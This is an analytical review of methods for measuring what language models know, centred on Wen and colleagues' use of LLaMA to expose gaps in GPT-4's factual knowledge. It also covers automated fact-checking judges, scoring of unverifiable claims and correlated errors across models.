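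These figures allow a rough estimate of LLaMA's real accuracy. If 48.1% of its answers were ambiguous and 75.12% of those were correct, about 36% of all its answers were both new and correct, assuming that no repeated answer counted as ambiguous. Since 67% of all its answers were new, this suggests that about 54% of the new ones were correct.

The selection also inflates GPT-4's apparent error rate. The two judges disagreed on 62.43% of the answers in the table, but those disagreements make up only about 45% of all LLaMA's new answers. Wen and colleagues interpret the 24.92% that GPT-4 labelled unverifiable as a sign that it recognised the limits of its knowledge, although the same answers count among its wrong evaluations.

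### Checking the printed examples

Wen and colleagues print six answers with their labels, along with GPT-4's reply to a related question about each. The last column of the table compares the labels with the facts.

| Answer | GPT-4's reply to the related question | Label in the paper | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberries | They contain small amounts of vitamin A | Unqualified answer | Yes |
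| Plantains | They are not very high in vitamin A | Hidden correct answer | Doubtful |
| Malabo | It has two official languages, Spanish and Pidgin English | Hidden correct answer | Yes |
| Rome | Its official language is Italian, not Latin | Unexpected wrong evaluation | No |
| Portsmouth Harbor Light | It is on New Castle Island, New Hampshire | Inaccurate evaluation | Doubtful |
| Sand Island Light | It is on Sand Island, off the coast of Alabama | Unqualified answer | Defensible |

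The paper's clearest error is to count GPT-4 as wrong for rejecting Rome as a capital with more than two official languages. A 1999 Italian law names Italian as the country's official language, and Latin has no such status. The confusion may come from the Holy See, which uses Latin for official documents, but the Holy See governs Vatican City, a separate state surrounded by Rome.

The label for Malabo is right. Malabo was the capital of Equatorial Guinea when the paper appeared, and the country's official languages are Spanish, French and Portuguese. Many people there speak Pidgin English, but it is not an official language, so GPT-4 was wrong about both the number of official languages and one of their names.

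Portsmouth Harbor Light stands in New Castle, New Hampshire, a town made up of islands at the mouth of the Piscataqua River, so GPT-4 named the right place. Copilot may have rejected the lighthouse because an island in a river mouth is arguably not in the Atlantic Ocean. Sand Island is a similar case because it lies in the Gulf of Mexico, which some definitions include in the Atlantic.

Whether plantains are rich in vitamin A depends on what "rich" means. They have roughly 60 micrograms per 100 grams, less than a tenth of the daily value on US food labels. US rules allow the label "rich in" only if a serving provides at least a fifth of that value. By this standard, GPT-4's reply was right and plantains are not a correct answer.

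Three of the six labels are therefore wrong or doubtful, and all three make GPT-4 look less knowledgeable than it was. Wen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their categories, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole dataset.

The paper doesn't report a verdict on Toronto or São Paulo, which are provincial and state capitals, not national ones. Of the 17 places that LLaMA added to GPT-4's list of capitals, only Malabo clearly belongs there. A lenient judge might also accept Lima, Bogotá, Caracas and Mexico City, because their countries give indigenous languages some legal status. Even then, only five of the 17 would be correct. That is far below 75%, though one list can't establish LLaMA's average accuracy. If GPT-4 and Copilot both rejected Toronto, it would fit none of the four categories and would be left out of the table.

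### How wrong labels change the results

Whenever Copilot is wrong and GPT-4 is right, the method records an error by GPT-4. Suppose both judges only answer yes or no, GPT-4 is wrong on a share g of the answers, Copilot is wrong on a share s, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on a share

D = g(1 − s) + s(1 − g)

With D at 29.73%, GPT-4's error rate is also 29.73% if Copilot is never wrong. It is about 25% if Copilot is wrong on 10% of the answers, and about 16% if Copilot is wrong on 20%. Shared errors raise GPT-4's error rate, because the method does not detect an answer that both judges get wrong.

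The share of questions with at least one faulty answer is even more sensitive to Copilot's mistakes. If Copilot wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, it would have about a 49% chance of marking at least one answer as faulty in a list of 13 correct ones. Part of the 82.90% could therefore come from Copilot's mistakes.

Human labels can be unreliable too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the task is to decide whether the document supports the statement. The team selected examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the existing label and three model judges approved that model's reasoning. People then inspected these 344 examples.

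| Result of the inspection | Examples |
|---|---|
| The existing label was wrong | 117 |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 |
| The language model was wrong | 68 |

The model was clearly at fault in only a fifth of these disagreements. That share would probably be higher among all disagreements, because the screening favoured models that reasoned well, but counting every disagreement here as the model's mistake would have been wrong in most cases. When Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, dropped from second to fifth in the ranking of fact-checkers.

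About 38% of the ambiguous examples lacked necessary context, and 30% could reasonably be read in more than one way. Wen and colleagues' questions can have the same problems. For example, "capitals where more than two languages are considered official" could refer to the official languages of the city or of the country.

### How reliable automated judges are

Judging whether an answer is true is easier with a correct answer to compare it to. *Blind Men and the Elephant* used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge responses about little-known facts against reference answers. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 90–93% of the time, and it ranked the four tested models in the same order as the annotators did. This agreement shows only that the judge can compare answers with a reference, not that it can determine the truth about an obscure fact without one.

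Judges that have to search for evidence make more errors, especially when they reject a claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examines VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from a response and checks each against ten web search results. If VeriScore finds no supporting evidence for a true claim, it gives the claim the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts and agreed on 78% of them. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

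A judge with this pattern of errors makes a model look less accurate than it is. If the same error rates applied to Copilot, about 72% of GPT-4's late answers would be true, instead of 60%. The 72% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured Copilot's error rates on Wen and colleagues' questions.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For methods that produced long responses, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

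Changing the judge can also change the results. Amatya and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the labels on a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared two judges on 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported and a language model judge labeled 11.0% unsupported, but only 8.7% were labeled unsupported by both. Finance had the most unsupported claims under both judges, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

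Agreement is sometimes much better. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that three recent models matched human labels on 80–95% of claims, depending on the model and the annotator. Part of the difference came from how strict each judge was. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it judged overstatement more strictly.

A search for an obscure name can return a page about something else with a similar name, which *R2VC* (2026) reports is the most common retrieval failure. This could easily happen with "Sand Island Light", because another lighthouse of that name stands in Lake Superior. *VeriFastScore* (2025) estimates an error rate of 8.5% for a faster version of VeriScore, based on one researcher's check of 401 claims. The researcher also judged about 10% of the claims unverifiable because they lacked details such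 as names or dates, and found that vague claims tended to bring up irrelevant evidence.

### Facts too obscure to check

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show in *LLMpedia* what happens as subjects become more obscure. They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and using the links in each article to choose further subjects. A smaller model then checked up to ten claims from each sampled article against Wikipedia.

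| Links from the first article | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The last three columns cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article. For subjects without one, the judge used a selection of trusted websites. It found support for 57.6% of the claims and evidence against 0.6%, and could not verify the other 41.8%. These figures exclude the 28% of subjects for which it found no usable evidence.

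Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the checks cannot verify what it knows. But the same results could come from a model that invents details. The judge could mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicted it. If a model makes up the year a village school opened, there may be no source for the real year, so the invented year would be unverifiable rather than refuted.

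The rule does prevent the common mistake of treating a claim as contradicted because a source doesn't mention it. Even with the rule in the prompt, the judge sometimes made this mistake, and a program had to correct 2.3% of its "refuted" verdicts. The "refuted" verdicts were also the least reliable. A human checker agreed with 82% of them when the evidence came from Wikipedia, and with seven out of ten when it came from other websites.

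Wen and colleagues' published prompt for Copilot contains no such rule. Copilot labeled only 8.55% of GPT-4's late answers unverifiable and 31.60% incorrect, so it may sometimes have labeled an answer incorrect because it found no support. The figures alone can't prove this because the tasks differ too much.

For some list questions, an answer's absence from a source is evidence that the answer is wrong. If a complete list of a country's official languages leaves out Latin, Latin is not official there. But a web page that describes numbats in Australia without mentioning other countries doesn't show whether they live anywhere else. A judge therefore has to determine whether its source is meant to be complete.

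### How to score unverifiable answers

Wen and colleagues count both unverifiable and incorrect answers as unqualified. VeriScore also gives no credit for unsupported claims. *Nomad* (2026), which scores research reports, gives a claim 0.25 points if its cited source cannot be retrieved, because a missing source does not contradict the claim. Saeed and Razniewski report both the share of all claims that are supported and a measure of precision that excludes unverifiable claims.

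The table applies these rules to GPT-4's late answers and GPT-5-mini's articles, using only subjects found in Wikipedia for the articles.

| Treatment of unverifiable answers | GPT-4's late answers | GPT-5-mini, random articles | GPT-5-mini, six links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 59.9% | 68.4% | 56.0% |
| Count as a quarter right | 62.0% | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| Leave out | 65.4% | 97.1% | 96.5% |

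The rule changes the score by less than six percentage points for GPT-4 but by about 40 points for GPT-5-mini's articles six links away, so a single figure would be misleading.

Leaving out unverifiable answers also rewards a model for making claims that nobody can check. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) avoids this by using the percentage of all claims that have full support as its main score. It also reports the percentage of claims the evaluator could assess, and the percentage of those that had full support. For GPT-4's late answers, the three figures would be 59.9%, 91.5% and 65.4%.

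"Unverifiable" can cover different problems. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) uses the label "not enough evidence" both when the search results do not cover part of a claim and when they conflict. More searching might settle the first kind. The sources may agree on where Portsmouth Harbor Light stands, but a researcher would still have to decide what counts as an island in the Atlantic before judging the answer.

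A study of what a model knows can also report the error rate as a range. If Copilot's other verdicts are right, between 31.6% and 40.2% of GPT-4's late answers were wrong, depending on how many of the unverifiable answers were true. The same calculation gives 1% to 44% for GPT-5-mini's articles six links away.

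## Whether one model's answers reveal another model's ignorance

Wen and colleagues count a true answer from LLaMA as beyond GPT-4's knowledge boundary if GPT-4 left it out, but the answer may still be within that boundary.

Suppose a question has 100 right answers and GPT-4 would recognise 80 of them. It lists 48 of those 80, plus one of the other 20 by a lucky guess. Of the 51 right answers it leaves out, it would recognise 32 and fail to recognise 19. Before seeing the list, a researcher would estimate a 20% chance that GPT-4 doesn't know a given right answer. If the list omits that answer, the chance rises to 19/51, or about 37%. The omission is some evidence of ignorance, but GPT-4 still probably knows the answer.

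### Two roles for the second model

Wen and colleagues use LLaMA in two ways, which rest on different assumptions. First, they use its probabilities to approximate GPT-4's. They assume that GPT-4 would assign low probability to LLaMA's new answers, but they do not test this. Second, they use LLaMA only to propose answers, which GPT-4 then judges. GPT-4's mistakes in these judgments show gaps in its knowledge.

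LLaMA would be worse at finding facts that GPT-4 lacks if it were a good stand-in for GPT-4. A perfect stand-in would give only answers that GPT-4 could also give, if rarely. To find facts that GPT-4 never learnt, LLaMA must have learnt them itself, and its probabilities for those facts should differ from GPT-4's.

A related experiment gives limited support for using one model as a stand-in for another. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets. To measure confidence in each answer, they used the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question. They calculated GPT-4's accuracy on the answers with the highest confidence scores, averaged over every possible cut-off.

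| Source of the confidence score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.5% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% |
| Llama 2 70B's probability | 82.1% |
| A mixture of the last two | 83.4% |

GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, so its own scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within that half. Llama 2's probabilities could be used to tell them apart, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

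This result concerns whole questions, so it does not show that Llama 2 can predict which of many answers to one question are improbable under GPT-4. For example, two models might do equally well at naming Australian animals, but one might leave out the numbat and the other the bilby.

LLaMA can fill its second role even if its probabilities don't resemble GPT-4's. If GPT-4 denies that the numbat is unique to Australia, it is wrong whether the name came from LLaMA or an encyclopedia. But this role supports a narrower conclusion, because a right answer no longer counts as a gap if GPT-4 accepts it when asked. GPT-4's error rate also depends on which names LLaMA proposes.

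### Two missing controls

To test whether a second model can stand in for the target, a researcher could replace GPT-4 with an open-weight target and read its probabilities directly. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a suitable calculation, called cross-model perplexity. One model reads another's answer, and the score shows how improbable it finds the answer's tokens:

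CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | question, earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the reading model gives each token. The score is 1 if p is 1 for every token, and 100 if p is 0.01 for every token.

Gorbett and Jana use the score to detect errors, but it could also test Wen and colleagues' assumption. A researcher would run the open-weight target on the second model's new answers, keeping the target's own earlier list in the prompt. If the second model is a good stand-in for the target, both models should rank these answers similarly by probability.

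If the target model's weights are open, a researcher could also suppress the known answers in the target. If the target then produced the same new answers as the second model, this would show that it was already able to give them.

Wen and colleagues could have made a simpler check by comparing GPT-4's new answers with LLaMA's, since they already had both. When they tested different methods, they asked GPT-4 for more answers, and about 46% of these were new. They do not report how many of the new answers matched LLaMA's new answers, but GPT-4 could give any that did without LLaMA's help.

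Testing whether LLaMA is a useful source of candidates requires a different control, which compares its answers with random names of the right type. For the question about lighthouses, a researcher could draw names from a register, keeping the proportion of right answers the same as in LLaMA's list. If GPT-4 misjudged the random names as often as LLaMA's answers, LLaMA would be no better than the register at finding gaps in GPT-4's knowledge.

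The random names would also have to be about as plausible as LLaMA's. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B judge answers to trivia questions. Their measure, d′, is zero for guessing and rises as the model gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Wrong answers that Gemma judged | d′ | Share it accepted |
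|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1.67 | 68% |
| Plausible ones it had not given | 2.57 | about 31% |
| Unrelated ones it had not given | 5.08 | about 1% |

The last two percentages are calculated from d′ and the reported measure of Gemma's tendency to say yes. If GPT-4 follows the same pattern, it would easily reject the Eiffel Tower as a lighthouse on an Atlantic island, but it might accept a lighthouse that is actually on the nearby mainland. If the control used only unrelated names, LLaMA's answers would seem especially good at exposing ignorance when they were only more plausible than those names.

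### Models that test each other

Other researchers use a second model to decide when the first should decline to answer. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, propose two ways of doing this:

- **Cooperate.** Several reviewers comment on the model's answer, and a judge model reads the comments and accepts or rejects it. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model prompted to act as an expert in different fields.
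- **Compete.** Other models write alternative answers, each with a supporting passage. The first model reads each passage and answers the question again. If its answer changes in most cases, it should decline.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT on four datasets. They mainly measured abstain accuracy, which is the share of questions that the model was right to answer or decline, and reliable accuracy, which is the share of given answers that were right. The new methods improved abstain accuracy by up to 19.3% over the strongest of 11 existing methods and had the best reliable accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

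The results varied with the model and the measure. The table shows four methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first is an existing method that needs no second model. With this method, a model declines to answer when its own sampled answers disagree too much.

| Method | Mistral: reliable | Mistral: abstain | ChatGPT: reliable | ChatGPT: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among its own samples | 60.4% | 64.1% | 76.6% | 74.3% |
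| Cooperate, same model reviews | 57.1% | 56.4% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Cooperate, other models review | 68.8% | 71.2% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| Compete | 73.5% | 64.0% | 94.7% | 60.2% |

With Compete, 94.7% of ChatGPT's answers were right, but the published scores imply that it answered only about 34% of the questions and declined another 38% that it would have got right. Treating every refusal as a gap in knowledge would therefore greatly overstate what ChatGPT doesn't know.

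Mistral benefited more from other models' reviews than from its own, while ChatGPT benefited more from its own. One possible reason is that the other models could add less to what ChatGPT already knew.

Compete relies on how the first model responds to the other models' answers, so those answers don't need to be right. The other models' role is similar to LLaMA's as a source of candidates. But like iterative prompting, Compete can misclassify a switch from one right answer to another as a gap in knowledge. Feng and colleagues also tested ambiguous questions, but they assumed that a model should always decline to answer them.

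### Disagreement between models

Other methods treat disagreement between models as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models:

aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

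total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose one model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and the other models always name Canberra. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1. The measure can flag a wrong answer even when the model repeats it every time.

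Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks. They drew two answers from each model to calculate total uncertainty, and ten answers from a single model for comparison. On average, total uncertainty predicted errors better than aleatoric uncertainty on every task. Its AUROC was 0.15 higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 0.13 higher on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using total uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

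The epistemic measure worked worst on tasks where the models answered different questions correctly. When one model was right on these tasks, the others were often wrong, so the right answer got a high uncertainty score. But these are also the tasks where a second model has the most facts to add. Disagreement can therefore be a poor guide to which model is wrong, even when the models' knowledge differs greatly.

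Gorbett and Jana's perplexity score also works best on some questions with one right answer. On MMLU, it had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's entropy. On trivia questions, the answering model's own uncertainty sometimes did better. On one version of TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on Llama-3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama's own perplexity.

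Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may work badly when several answers are right, as Tomov and colleagues found for ensembles. Perplexity has the same weakness, since a model may give "numbat" a low probability because it gave "koala" a high one, even when both are correct.

### Gaps that models share

Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a fact that none of the models has learned. If few web pages mention a rare marsupial, GPT-4 and LLaMA may both fail to learn about it. LLaMA's answers then never include it, so GPT-4 never has to evaluate it. If many pages wrongly state that echidnas live only in Australia, both models may learn this mistake and give the same wrong answer.

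Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show how to separate the uncertainty that disagreement reveals from the part it misses. They start with a model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. They then compare the average loss of several models with the loss after pooling their predictions:

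average loss − E = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

E is the loss that would remain with perfect knowledge. The first bracket is the visible part, which is zero when the models agree. The second is the invisible part, which includes mistakes that all the models share.

Suppose a question has one certain answer, so E is zero, and two models give that answer these probabilities:

| Probabilities of the right answer | Average loss | Visible part | Invisible part |
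|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

Both pairs have the same average loss, but the second pair shows no disagreement about the right answer.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated both parts for several families of open-weight models. Their results imply that making a model ten times larger shrinks the visible part by 24–37% and the invisible part by 42–53%. Disagreement should therefore reveal a growing share of what larger models lack. However, many of the models they compared were separately trained copies of the same design, and the test measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether they knew particular facts.

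Research on multiple-choice questions is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the analysis accounted for shared developers.

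Some of this agreement may have other causes. One wrong option can be more plausible than the rest, and a mistake in the answer key would make accurate models appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and both explanations could apply to that result too. If the answer key is right, comparing those models would not reveal the correct answers to these questions.

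*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models on science and mathematics questions. Models from different companies shared confident errors more often than chance would predict.

Choosing a second model from another family may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim:

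p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing the second model with one that lowers ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 30% of false claims instead of 20%, the figure rises to 10.8%.

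Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by training classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

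Different models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared numerical representations of the responses, where a similarity of 1 means the representations match. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety.

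Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of these responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Pairs of responses to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some of the effect remains, but neither paper compares the models with people.

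Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 other models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the models also made 36 other comparisons. This suggests shared habits more than shared ignorance, since models that usually write about rivers can write about something else. Suppressing GPT-4's answers can push LLaMA away from common choices, but only towards answers it has learnt.

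### Results beyond GPT-4 and LLaMA 2

Wen and colleagues tested only one target, GPT-4-Turbo, with two sizes of LLaMA 2 as the second model. They published their code and data.

No replication on models from 2025 or 2026 has been found, although one may exist. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as related work but defines the knowledge boundary differently. Wang and Lu's question-writing system does not search for missing answers.

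The method needs only text from its target, so a researcher could apply it to a current black-box model. The second model would probably have to change, since LLaMA-2-13B may have little knowledge that a much stronger target lacks. The suppression strength, λ, would also need adjusting. With Llama 3 8B, which has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, an average token would keep about 3% of its mark, compared with 16% for LLaMA-2-13B. A λ of 80 would suppress known answers only about a fifth as strongly.

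A target model that reasons before answering might also leave out fewer answers that it knows. In Chen and colleagues' word test, reasoning nearly closed the gap between GPT-5.1's ability to judge answers and its ability to list them. If the same happened with facts, a missing answer would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't know it than it was for GPT-4.
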